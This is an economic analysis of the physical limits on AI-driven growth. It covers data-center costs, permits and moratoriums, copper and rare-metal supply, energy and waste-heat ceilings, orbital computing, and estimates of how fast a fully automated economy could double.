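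Goldman Sachs economists found that data-center construction earns gross margins more than twice those on other kinds of building, and that this has pulled labor and equipment away from other projects. But they estimate that AI borrowing has raised other companies' interest rates by only 0.05 percentage points and may have reduced their investment by $10 billion. They think claims that AI is crowding out a lot of other activity are exaggerated.

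### Higher costs or less computing

Data-center construction costs rose 13 percent in 2026, according to the consultancy Turner & Townsend's survey of more than 500 projects. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) lists demand for computing, tight electricity supplies and rushed schedules among the causes. The building accounts for $1.3 billion of the one-gigawatt site's $7.2 billion yearly cost, so a 13 percent increase makes computation only about 2 percent more expensive. Doubling the pay of everyone on the site would add less than 5 percent.

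Higher construction costs also account for little of the growth in spending. Even if everything the five companies buy became 13 percent more expensive in 2026, their forecast spending would still buy about 75 percent more than in 2025.

There is little evidence that a shortage of workers has stopped data centers from opening. Voltgrid News points out that CNBC's report named no project with a measured delay. KPMG economist Maleyev says energy costs, local opposition and queues for grid connections determine how fast projects move. So far, the shortage seems to have raised costs and slowed other construction more than it has reduced computing capacity.

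Equipment shortages have probably limited capacity more than labor shortages have, because overtime can ease a shortage of electricians, but a site can't open without a transformer. BloombergNEF's forecast of how many US data centers won't be built because of energy constraints includes equipment delays, but it doesn't separate delays in getting turbines and transformers from delays in grid connections. Nobody seems to have measured how much computing capacity is already missing because equipment arrived late.

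## Land, minerals and the planet's physical limits

Manufacturers can build more transformers if they expect to sell them, but nobody can make more land or replenish mined ore. Even with enough power equipment and electricians, an AI sector would need land and metal to build its facilities.

### How much land AI needs

A one-gigawatt data center takes up very roughly 1,000 acres. Running it on solar power would take about 20,000 acres of solar farm (31 square miles), plus batteries for the night. This assumes the data center draws 0.8 gigawatts on average and a solar farm in a sunny region yields about 10 watts per square meter of site, averaged over a year.

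An organic economy would have needed far more land. Even at Wrigley's upper yield, a wood-burning power station with an efficiency of one-third would need about 2.6 million acres of woodland to supply the same electricity. Fourteen such data centers would need about the area of England and Wales.

If American AI data centers reach 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, as Ostrovsky calculates they could, powering them all with solar farms would take about 2 million acres, or 0.1 percent of the contiguous United States. Land area will therefore not limit AI this decade. But if capacity then doubled ten more times with no gain in efficiency, the solar farms would cover the entire country.

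Developers lack land with a power connection and permission to build. Mills (2026), in *Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers*, reports that prices in some Texas markets have risen from $40,000 to $300,000 an acre. Texas has plenty of land, so most of the increase is probably a scarcity premium on the few suitable sites. Mills also quotes a lobbyist for Virginia homebuilders who says data centers are outbidding them across much of Northern Virginia.

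Expensive land is a much bigger problem for homebuilders than for AI companies. At $300,000 an acre, 1,000 acres cost $300 million, or 1 percent of the $30 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center and its chips. If land rises by $260,000 an acre to reach that price, a builder who puts four houses on an acre pays $65,000 more per house.

### Local opposition in 2026

American cities and counties have imposed more than 300 bans and pauses on data centers since 2023, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). Residents object to higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution.

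*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters in the November elections favored tighter control of data centers in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided by the time of writing. These places may not be typical, since a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. Opposition also stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their planned investment at $64 billion, which would pay for about two gigawatts of capacity if it includes chips, or about six if it covers only buildings.

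These local bans have so far delayed little construction. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found that about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers were in areas with a moratorium, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoriums didn't apply to the project's site or the permit it needed, or ended before the developer needed approval.

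State governments can do more to restrict data centers. New York was the first to impose a statewide moratorium, which pauses environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Texas, the largest market, stopped issuing some state environmental permits in September, which also delays on-site power plants. In October, Oregon froze air and water-discharge permits until July 2027.

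Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counts nine states whose governors or governors-elect have imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 158.6 gigawatts of planned data centers, including 88.4 in Texas. The winners promised pauses only until new rules are in place. The 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide are less exposed to the pauses.

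Projects due in 2028 face the greatest danger, according to Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (SemiAnalysis, 2026). Roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest states is already under construction, while most of the 62.2 gigawatts they expect nationally in 2028 is not. Texas accounts for nearly 30 percent of the 2028 figure. If the Texas freeze lasts through the legislative session that ends in May 2027, it will have run for about eight months. If every Texas project due in 2028 were delayed by that long, and their original opening dates were spread evenly over the year, about 12 gigawatts, a fifth of the national total, would open in 2029 instead. The real delay would be smaller because some projects already have their permits.

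SemiAnalysis may be too optimistic about construction in general. Its *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner has guessed about 25. Its forecasts for the United States are also far higher than BloombergNEF's.

### How permission differs from a physical limit

Limits set by permission can appear and disappear much faster than physical ones. A governor can reopen a permit office in a day, but no English king could have made an acre of coppice grow twice as fast. Developers who had planned for Texas's geography and power supply had little way to plan for a permit freeze that began in September.

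Higher copper prices give miners a reason to dig more, but higher land prices do little to persuade the neighbors who vote on a data center. The landowner gets the money, and the neighbors still have to live with the noise and higher bills. If each new data center also makes people elsewhere more hostile to such projects, growth will reduce the number of places willing to accept one.

Developers can pay households near a site. Giving $1,000 a year to each of 50,000 households would cost $50 million, less than 1 percent of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site and far less than the revenue lost in a year's delay. Some developers already offer credits toward household electricity bills. Barkin and colleagues are less worried about candidates who want conditions than about those who want a pause, because a pause would delay AI, while a developer can meet conditions at added cost, such as by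 paying for a grid upgrade or changing a cooling system, and then build.

A lack of permission would cap the sector only if governments kept refusing nearly everywhere that developers might build. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to hold back growth for that long. They point out that England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, and that smugglers defeated both bans. Data centers are much harder to smuggle than blueprints, but a company that can't build in Texas can try Ohio or another country, and governments that fear falling behind have a reason to approve the project.

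### Copper demand and prices

Data centers use about 2 percent of the world's copper, counting only the metal they buy themselves. Including the power lines and substations they need, they use three to four times as much base metal, according to Wood Mackenzie research described by Jardim (2026) in *Grid infrastructure requirements reshape base metals demand outlook to 2040*. If the same multiple holds for copper, their share is 6 to 8 percent.

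S&P Global expects world copper demand to grow from 28.3 million tons in 2025 to 42.4 million in 2040, or 2.7 percent a year. It attributes only about 2 million tons of the increase to AI and more than 7 million to electric vehicles, renewable power, grids and similar uses (Paul 2026, *Global Copper Demand Set To Soar 50% By 2040*). The AI estimate assumes that growth in data centers' copper use will slow sharply. If that use kept growing at Morgan Stanley's forecast rate of about 35 percent a year, it would rise by 2 million tons by about 2030 instead of 2040.

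S&P Global also projects a copper shortfall of around 10 million tons in 2040. Buyers can't use copper that hasn't been produced, so the price would rise until some of them used less or supply increased.

Copper reached a record $14,779 a ton in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000 as investors await US data* (2026). IANS's *Copper hits record high above $14,500 on US tariff fears* (2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to traders who moved metal into the United States in case the government imposed a tariff, so AI was not the main reason. World inventories were still fairly high, but mine output had fallen nearly 1 percent in the first half of the year. A high price does little to increase supply when a new mine takes 17 years.

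AI companies can easily afford copper at this price. If a one-gigawatt data center contains 30,000 tons of copper, the metal costs about $440 million, or 1.5 percent of the cost of the site and its chips. If the price of copper doubled, the total would rise by another 1.5 percent. As with electricity, other buyers would bear most of the burden.

### Poorer ore

Miners dig the best ore first. The average copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today, so producing a ton of metal now requires processing at least 200 tons of ore instead of 50. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how much further ore grades could fall.

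People have mined about 800 million tons of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, wires and machines. Binder therefore assumes that doubling the world's capital stock means roughly doubling that total, to 1,600 million tons. The equipment needed to mine a ton of copper rises in proportion to the amount of ore processed. Smelting costs stay the same because mills first turn every ore into a similar concentrate.

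| Size of capital stock | Further copper needed (million tons) | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Ore per ton of copper | Mining capital per ton of copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | – | 0.5% | 200 tons | 1 |
| 2 times | 800 | 0.37% | 270 tons | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 3,200 | 0.25% | 400 tons | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 7,200 | 0.15% | 670 tons | 3.3 |

The first doubling would use most of the 980 million tons of copper reserves, the deposits that miners can profitably work today. A fivefold expansion would need more than the 2,100 million tons that geologists have identified. A tenfold expansion would need more than the 5,000 to 6,000 million tons that they think exist in total, including undiscovered deposits. The multiplier of 3.3 is therefore too low if copper use grows in proportion to capital, and Binder accepts that the extrapolation probably breaks down at this point.

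Other assumptions make the table too pessimistic. It leaves out better mining technology, recycling gains, substitution and seabed mining. Rock nodules in the Pacific's Clarion-Clipperton Zone hold about 230 million tons of copper, ten years of current mine output. Binder considers the lack of international rules a bigger obstacle to mining them than the technology. The energy needed may also rise more slowly than the amount of equipment. Binder cites a study of 34 metals, which implies that mining 0.15 percent ore instead of 0.5 percent ore would only about double the energy needed per ton.

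The rate of copper mining is a nearer limit than the amount of copper that exists. Mines produce about 23 million tons a year, so 800 million tons would take 35 years at today's rate. A world economy growing by 30 percent a year would double its capital in 2.6 years. Without substitution, mines would have to produce the 800 million tons in that time, at an average of 13 times today's output.

### The mineralogical barrier

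In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that copper and other scarce metals occur in two different forms. In ore, the metal forms its own mineral grains, and a mill can crush the rock and float these grains away from the waste. In ordinary rock, copper atoms replace other atoms inside the crystals of common minerals, and extracting them requires chemically destroying the rock. Skinner thought little copper occurred in forms between these two.

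Copper's *mineralogical barrier* probably lies at an ore grade of about 0.1 percent. Binder reports that below this grade, the energy needed per ton would increase by an estimated 100 to 1,000 times. Crushing and flotation already become impractical at about 0.2 percent.

Common rock could therefore supply almost unlimited copper, but that copper could easily cost more than 100 times as much as copper does now, which would make it too expensive to serve as a backstop in the earlier two-input example. Iron and aluminum don't face this barrier because they are abundant enough to form their own minerals almost everywhere.

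Aluminum is a much better backstop for copper. It conducts 61 percent as well, so an aluminum wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to match a copper one, but it still weighs only half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminum, and Binder estimates that motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones.

Replacing copper with aluminum in data centers would add little to the demand for power. Smelting a ton of aluminum takes about 15 megawatt-hours, and half a ton of aluminum replaces a ton of copper, so the electricity to replace each ton of copper would cost about $600 at $80 per megawatt-hour. Replacing all the copper that data centers are expected to use in 2026 would take 5.6 terawatt-hours, about 1 percent of the electricity they used in 2025.

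S&P Global is more pessimistic about substitution, but the two views can be reconciled. Bulky aluminum cables are a poor choice in a crowded server rack as long as copper is only 1.5 percent of the total cost. If copper became ten times more expensive, designers would have a good reason to make room for aluminum. Manufacturers would need time to redesign and test their equipment, but copper is unlikely to put a lasting cap on the sector's growth because it can be replaced.

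### Metals that depend on other metals

Miners rarely dig for *by-products*, metals they obtain while producing something else. Suppose a mine earns $98 from its main metal for every $2 from a by-product. If the by-product's price triples, the mine's revenue rises only 4 percent, which is seldom enough to justify a larger mine. Once producers are recovering all of the by-product they can, a higher price therefore barely increases its supply.

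Dysprosium is a rare-earth element that helps the magnets in motors keep working at high temperatures. It makes up 2 to 4 percent of such a magnet. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so mining more dysprosium also produces more of the others. Binder estimates that if magnet demand grew five- to tenfold, miners would have to process 50 to 100 times the weight of the dysprosium they wanted and stockpile or discard much of the rest. If the economy were ten times its current size, each ton would need about seven times as much mining capital. Motors without rare earths exist, but ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

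Gallium, which is used in efficient power electronics, comes mainly from refining bauxite, the ore of aluminum. Its supply has more room to grow. Bauxite typically contains about 50 grams of gallium a ton, so the 450 million tons mined each year hold more than 20,000 tons of it, but the world produces less than 1,000 tons a year. Refineries can't recover all of the rest, but many could install equipment to recover some.

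China is the main source of both gallium and dysprosium. It began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and for dysprosium in 2025. These controls are another limit that depends on permission, and a government can tighten or lift them quickly. Other countries can respond by building refineries, but the owners risk heavy losses if China resumes cheap exports.

### How much room the planet leaves

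Erdil and Besiroglu ask how much the world economy could grow before it ran out of sunlight or land, assuming no improvement in efficiency. They compare the 44 quadrillion watts of sunlight reaching the Earth with the 40 trillion watts of energy people use, and find that energy use could grow about 1,100-fold. Cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold, which Erdil and Besiroglu round to 100-fold.

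The energy figures are too cautious. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1,361 watts per square meter, and the Earth has a cross-section of 128 trillion square meters, so it intercepts about 174 quadrillion watts. People use only about 20 trillion watts, so the ratio of intercepted sunlight to human energy use is closer to 8,700.

Most of that sunlight is out of practical reach, however, because collecting it takes land. At 10 watts per square meter, solar farms covering all 100 million square kilometers of habitable land would produce one quadrillion watts, only 50 times today's energy use. Electricity does perhaps three times as much useful work as the same amount of energy in fuel, which would raise the multiple to 150. Deserts, oceans and better panels would add more, but farms and forests would need much of the habitable land.

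Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that a 100-fold expansion is compatible with explosive growth if the transition to full automation takes "20 years or less". At a steady 30 percent a year, output would reach a 100-fold limit in 17.6 years and a 67-fold limit in 16. A 100-fold expansion spread evenly over 20 years means growth of only 26 percent a year. Their conclusion can still hold if growth is uneven, because they count growth as explosive if it exceeds 30 percent in a single year.

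Even large errors in these estimates change the dates very little. Eight times as much room would add only eight years at 30 percent growth. Improving efficiency by 2.44 percent a year, the pace American businesses achieved after 1973, would delay a 100-fold rise in energy use by less than two years. The planet therefore has room for only a short period of explosive growth, unless efficiency improves far faster than it has in most of the economy.

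### Waste heat

Erdil and Besiroglu leave out waste heat, a limit that applies even if energy is free. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. This heat now averages only 0.04 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface, compared with about 240 watts of absorbed sunlight.

| Energy use, compared with today | Waste heat (watts per square meter) | Years to reach it at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
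| 10 times | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 17.6 |
| 1,000 times | 39 | 26.3 |

If energy use grew to 100 times today's level, the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would. Most climate estimates put that warming at about 3°C in the long run, though the oceans would delay much of it. At 1,000 times today's level, the waste heat would equal a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth would probably become too hot for people long before energy use reached that level.

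The figures apply fully to nuclear power and fossil fuels, which release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar power adds less heat if its panels cover dark ground, since the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight. Dark panels over pale desert sand add considerably more. People could reflect some sunlight back into space to compensate, though that would create its own risks.

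### Data centers in orbit

Computers in space would need no land and would release their heat away from the Earth. In the right orbit the Sun shines almost all the time, so about 900 acres of panels with 20 percent efficiency could supply a constant gigawatt. A solar farm on the ground would need about 25,000 acres. The computers could shed heat only by radiation. Each square meter of radiator at 27°C sheds roughly 800 watts from its two sides, so a gigawatt needs about 300 acres of radiators.

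Companies have begun to test computing in orbit. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. The same month, Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

The cost of putting data centers in orbit depends mostly on launch. If the panels, radiators and computers together weigh 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data center weighs 20,000 tons. At $1,500 a kilogram, launching it costs $30 billion, as much as a whole data center on the ground, including its chips. At $200 a kilogram, which Google's researchers think is possible by the mid-2030s, launch costs $4 billion. That is less than the cost of the building for a data center on the ground, but technicians couldn't easily repair or replace chips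 in orbit. SemiAnalysis sells a model of when orbit might become cheaper than the ground, with scenarios that run to 2050.

Building in orbit would also replace a shortage of sites with a shortage of rockets. Adding 50 gigawatts a year in space would require launching a million tons annually, or about 27 flights a day by a rocket that carries 100 tons.

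## Whether an automated sector could produce its own inputs

A company building data centers in Texas or in orbit has to buy turbines, rockets and power lines from factories that employ people. The fourth premise of the constraint argument is that a new sector cannot take over producing such inputs. This premise would be false if AI could do all the work along the supply chain, because the sector could then make its own machines and supply its own labor.

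### Labor in the place of land

The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution* compares labor today with land before the Industrial Revolution, since investment can't increase the supply of either. It relies on Bouscasse and colleagues' finding that land became much less important to British production after the mid-eighteenth century. If coal and steam freed Britain from its dependence on land, AI might free the modern economy from its dependence on labor. Growth could then speed up greatly even if technology improved in no other way.

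The post treats the growth of AI revenue as weak evidence about whether an automated sector could produce its own inputs. To escape the labor limit, AI would have to become most of the economy, and its whole supply chain would have to need very little labor. The post recommends measuring labor's share of that chain, from chip design to power generation, and says nobody serious has tried.

A company's own payroll understates labor's share of its revenue because its suppliers also pay workers. Suppose an AI company earns $100, pays its staff $10, keeps $50 for the owners of its equipment, and spends $40 on electricity, repairs and other services. If its suppliers, and their suppliers in turn, pay workers 60 percent of that $40, labor gets $34 of the $100. Ignoring taxes, the other 66 percent goes to capital, and economists call this the *network-adjusted capital share*.

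Researchers have begun to measure this share for some industries. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* shows that it is flat or falling slightly in American electronics manufacturing. The economist Phil Trammell, who works on the tracker, told Epoch AI that revenue from semiconductors has always split about evenly between capital and labor. The semiconductor data appear only every five years and cover only one part of AI's supply chain, but they do not indicate that the chain is becoming less reliant on human labor.

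Labor's share of the whole American economy fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is weak evidence about AI, because the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom, according to the economist Gregory Daco (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

A low labor share could also reflect high profits. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make, half of that in wages, and sells for $25,000. Labor gets 10 percent of the price. If competition cut the price to $5,000, labor would get 50 percent, even though making the chip would take just as many workers. As long as AI suppliers earn large profits, labor's share will understate how much they depend on people.

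### How fast an economy can copy itself

Imagine an economy with only robots and power plants. Each robot needs one unit of power capacity to run. In a year, a working robot can build either one more robot or one more unit of capacity, and nothing wears out. With 100 robots and 100 units, the best plan is for half the robots to build robots and half to build power plants. A year later there are 150 of each.

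This economy's *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest it can sustain with these methods, is 50 percent a year. Building robots faster than that would leave some without power, and building power plants faster would leave some power unused. If a unit of capacity took two robot-years to build instead of one, growth would fall to 33 percent. If every robot also needed a human operator, and the number of operators grew 1 percent a year, growth would eventually fall to 1 percent.

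An economy that starts with the wrong mix of robots and power loses time. With 100 robots but 40 units of power, only 40 robots can work in the first year, and all of them should build power plants. In the second year 80 can work, and if 50 of them build power plants and 30 build robots, the economy reaches 130 robots and 130 units of power. It then grows 50 percent a year, about 16 months behind an economy that started with 100 of each.

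The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate for any number of goods. When everything grows at rate g and nobody consumes anything, the output of each good has to equal

amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × stock of that good in use as equipment

The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g at which this can hold for every good at once.

### A fully automated American economy

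Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculated this rate from US government tables for 2017. The tables list what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and Binder added data on the equipment each industry owns and how quickly that equipment wears out. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that robots and data centers replace all human labor and that no other technology improves.

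Replacing workers is cheap in this model. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year at $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The computing to run it costs even less.

Binder gives growth as a continuously compounded rate. At a rate g, output grows by a factor of e^g in a year and doubles in 0.693/g years, so a rate of 0.79 means growth of 120 percent a year. The table assumes that factories run day and night except for normal maintenance.

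| Case | Rate | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0.79 | 120% | 10.5 months |
| Oil and gas take 5 times as much capital | 0.58 | 79% | 14 months |
| All power from nuclear | 0.50 | 65% | 17 months |
| All power from solar, with 4 hours of batteries | 0.45 | 57% | 18 months |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs, plus construction lags | 0.59 | 80% | 14 months |
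| The same, with about half of net output consumed | 0.32 | 38% | 26 months |

If factories kept their current hours, the growth rate under full automation would be 0.56 per year, which still means doubling in 15 months. The nuclear and solar cases use costs projected for 2030.

Such an economy grows so much faster than today's because it can reinvest far more. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Extra factories would be of little use without extra workers, but once machines can do the work, the economy can build the machines to run each new factory.

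The result does not depend much on the price of robots. If robot bodies and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in 18 months. But the estimate Binder uses for the computing needed to replace a worker has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, which is far wider than that tenfold increase. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder accepts that thousandfold higher computing costs could be a strong drag on growth, but expects falling AI costs to remove that drag before long.

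Binder also checked the method on 18 rich countries, using coarser data and assuming free labor. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, where the data look unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, so the result is not specific to American industry.

### Fuel and construction time

Poorer copper ore and the depletion of other metals would lower Binder's growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil matters much more. People have extracted nearly 1,600 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that about a third of the oil used so far went into building today's stock of buildings and machines. Doubling that stock while running the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels. A fivefold expansion would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, far more than is left.

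Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times today's size, and coal a much larger one, though burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate. A growing automated economy would therefore have to switch mostly to solar or nuclear power, and both need more capital.

A commenter pointed out that four hours of batteries is not enough for a reliable solar grid, and Binder agreed. In the model, solar power without storage gives a doubling time of 12 months, and four hours of batteries adds about six. If each extra hour of storage adds the same amount of time, twelve hours would raise the doubling time to about 31 months. But nuclear power gives faster growth once solar needs more than about three hours of storage, so the cost of nuclear power limits how much the need for storage can slow growth.

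Construction takes time as well. Binder's combined case assumes an average delay of one month before equipment becomes useful, and six months for buildings. Since builders use materials gradually, an average delay of six months corresponds to a building that takes a year to construct.

The combined rate of 0.59 looks too high for an economy without fossil fuels. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) doubles mining and fuel costs to represent both poorer ore and a more expensive power system, which lowers the rate to 0.70 before lags. But powering the economy with nuclear plants alone lowers it to 0.50. With the same lags, the rate is roughly 0.44 for nuclear and 0.40 for solar, so the economy would double every 19 to 21 months. Binder also puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than to one.

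Longer lags would slow growth further without capping it. If all capital takes L years to become useful, the machines starting work now date from when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). In an economy with one good, the growth rate then satisfies

g = g₀ × e^(−gL)

where g₀ is the rate without lags. Starting from 0.79, a lag of five years reduces growth to 0.24, and the economy doubles in just under three years. Even if everything took 17 years, like a copper mine, it would double about every six years.

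### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy produces the wrong mix of output for growth at these rates. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of American output, but 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would have to rise from 4.7 percent to nearly 20 percent.

Binder modeled the change with a simplified set of 71 industries. In the model, a planner decides what to build so that the economy reaches its fastest-growing mix as soon as possible, while people keep consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Among the industries that growth depends on, utilities expand most slowly because electricity is already a large industry and power plants need a lot of capital.

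| Years until utility output reaches | 2 times today's | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants keep their current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Plants run around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that construction has no lags and that the planner can reinvest everything beyond current consumption. The first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3 if plants run around the clock, new capital takes half a year to come into use, and the economy saves at most half of its output. With a one-year lag and 30 percent saving, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

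If the first doubling takes 4.3 years, electricity grows by an average of 17 percent a year. That is four times as fast as Bank of America expects US demand to grow, but slower than the 30 percent a year that a new sector might need. So even a fully automated sector would depend on the old economy's power plants for several years. Its own construction would loosen the limit only in the second doubling, when electricity would grow by about 35 percent a year.

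Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise during this period, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. That would repeat today's shortages of electricians and turbines on a much larger scale.

### Why a small start costs only a few years

A simpler calculation shows how much the old economy has to contribute. Let Y be the old economy's yearly output, which stays constant, and let s be the fraction of it that investors put into an automated sector. The sector's capital, K, grows because it reinvests everything it makes, at the von Neumann rate g, and because the old economy keeps adding to it:

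growth of K per year = gK + sY

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose it takes capital worth k years of output to produce as much as the old economy does. Total output has then doubled when K reaches kY, which happens after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s) years

The old economy's size, Y, cancels out. The share invested, s, appears only inside a logarithm, so it has much less effect than the growth rate. The table uses k = 3, which is roughly right for a whole modern economy.

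| Share of old economy's output invested | Years to double total output, g = 0.59 | Years to double total output, g = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| 2% | 7.6 | 12.8 |
| 0.1% | 12.7 | 22.7 |

The 13 percent is about what Americans now spend on buildings, machines and other physical capital. Cutting investment 130-fold, to 0.1 percent, delays the doubling by only eight years when g is 0.59. As long as the share is small, each halving of it adds about one doubling time, or 14 months, to the delay.

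Expensive inputs have just as little effect. If the rush of investment tripled the price of machinery, the same money would buy a third as many machines, and the doubling would be delayed by less than two years. Very high prices for inputs from the old economy therefore wouldn't hold an automated sector back for long, provided the sector can make everything it needs once it has its first machines. If it can't make some essential part, g is lower than the calculation assumes, which delays the sector much more than a smaller investment does.

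One commenter on Binder's calculation thinks the main obstacle could be doubling the output of cutting-edge semiconductors every year. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, even if they are assumed to be expensive, and that producers can make up for long lead times by building more factories. But Binder had not studied chips in detail and acknowledges that such a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. The tables divide the economy into 398 industries, which is too coarse to show whether a single type of machine in a chip factory is ten times harder to produce quickly than the average for its industry.

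### A second estimate, and an earlier stage

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar doubling time by simpler means in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They made two estimates of how fast robots and other machines could multiply if they used today's physical technology and had plentiful AI to direct them.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly factories could double their stock of physical capital by comparing the value they add with the capital they use. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Roughly half of the value goes to wages, but automated factories could run day and night, which they think would more than compensate. They also expect better management by AI to make factories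 two to four times as productive, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six manual workers earning $40,000 each would take five months. But a growing robot population also needs new factories, and building those within months would be extremely expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labor in the factories lowers it to about one year.

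The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder, among others, with suggesting that they compare output with capital. They also put less weight on the robot estimate. All these estimates assume that machines can do every job. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar expect an earlier stage in which AI can do office work but still needs people for physical work. AI would monitor workers through cameras and microphones, advise them, and coordinate large projects. They estimate that this could double each manual worker's output, that better-run firms could triple that, and that former office workers could double the number of people doing physical work. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 12, which they round to 10.

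A tenfold increase in physical output would also take far more machines, power and materials. Suppose labor initially accounts for 60 percent of costs and has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with everything else. If effective labor rises 12-fold and the other inputs stay the same, output rises only 2.2-fold under the two-input formula. If better management triples the output of machines and materials as well as workers, the increase is 5.5-fold. The rest of the tenfold increase would have to wait for new capital. Even a 2.2-fold increase would help an AI sector considerably, because the existing electricians and builders could finish more power plants.

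### Work that machines can't do

Everything so far assumes full automation, at least of the industries that make physical goods. Binder's argument requires AI to replace miners, welders and electricians, but not doctors or babysitters.

Binder thinks the automation of physical work would follow once AI can do every remote job. Some remote work already requires spatial reasoning and real-time control, and people have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. In that view, robots have mainly lacked a competent controller. Davidson and Hadshar are more cautious about timing and expect physical work to be automated later than office work, because it is more varied and companies have far less data on how people do it.

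Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. If production doubled every 14 months, that growth would take about five years. Binder expects AI to have learned to do the remaining tasks by then.

This reply works best if the remaining work is easy to learn. An accountant who loses a job to AI can't replace a licensed electrician without years of training. If the remaining tasks required skills that only 1 percent of workers had, growth would slow long before a 20-fold expansion unless others could learn those skills quickly. If AI never learned the last tasks, they would be weak links, and growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people got better at them.

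### Fixed production methods

Binder assumes that industries keep using the methods of 2017. This probably understates how fast an automated economy could grow, because American businesses chose those methods when labor was expensive and capital was cheap. A later part of the series lets producers drop offices and management services, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and return to older methods that used more labor and less equipment. The estimated growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. It rises partly because American industry has saved labor for decades by using more capital. With free labor, the economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017.

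But the von Neumann calculation includes no input whose supply is fixed. It assumes that twice as many factories always produce twice as much, so it cannot show whether growth would hit a limit. Binder can represent scarcity only by making extraction more expensive, which works for ore but not for waste heat or the area of the Earth. An economy that doubles every 14 months grows 100-fold in about eight years, and by then its waste heat could be warming the planet dangerously. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the first few doublings than about later ones.

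### Planners, permits and customers

In the transition model, a planner knows years in advance exactly how many turbines the economy will need. Real turbine makers lack that foresight and have good reasons to expand cautiously. AI might plan better than people do, but a reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* points out that prices also reveal what people want and how much they would pay, and that even a very capable AI might be unable to learn this any other way.

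The model also leaves out regulation, such as permits and town council decisions. Binder accepts that regulation will slow an industrial explosion, but thinks large profits and competition between states and between countries would make the explosion very hard to stop.

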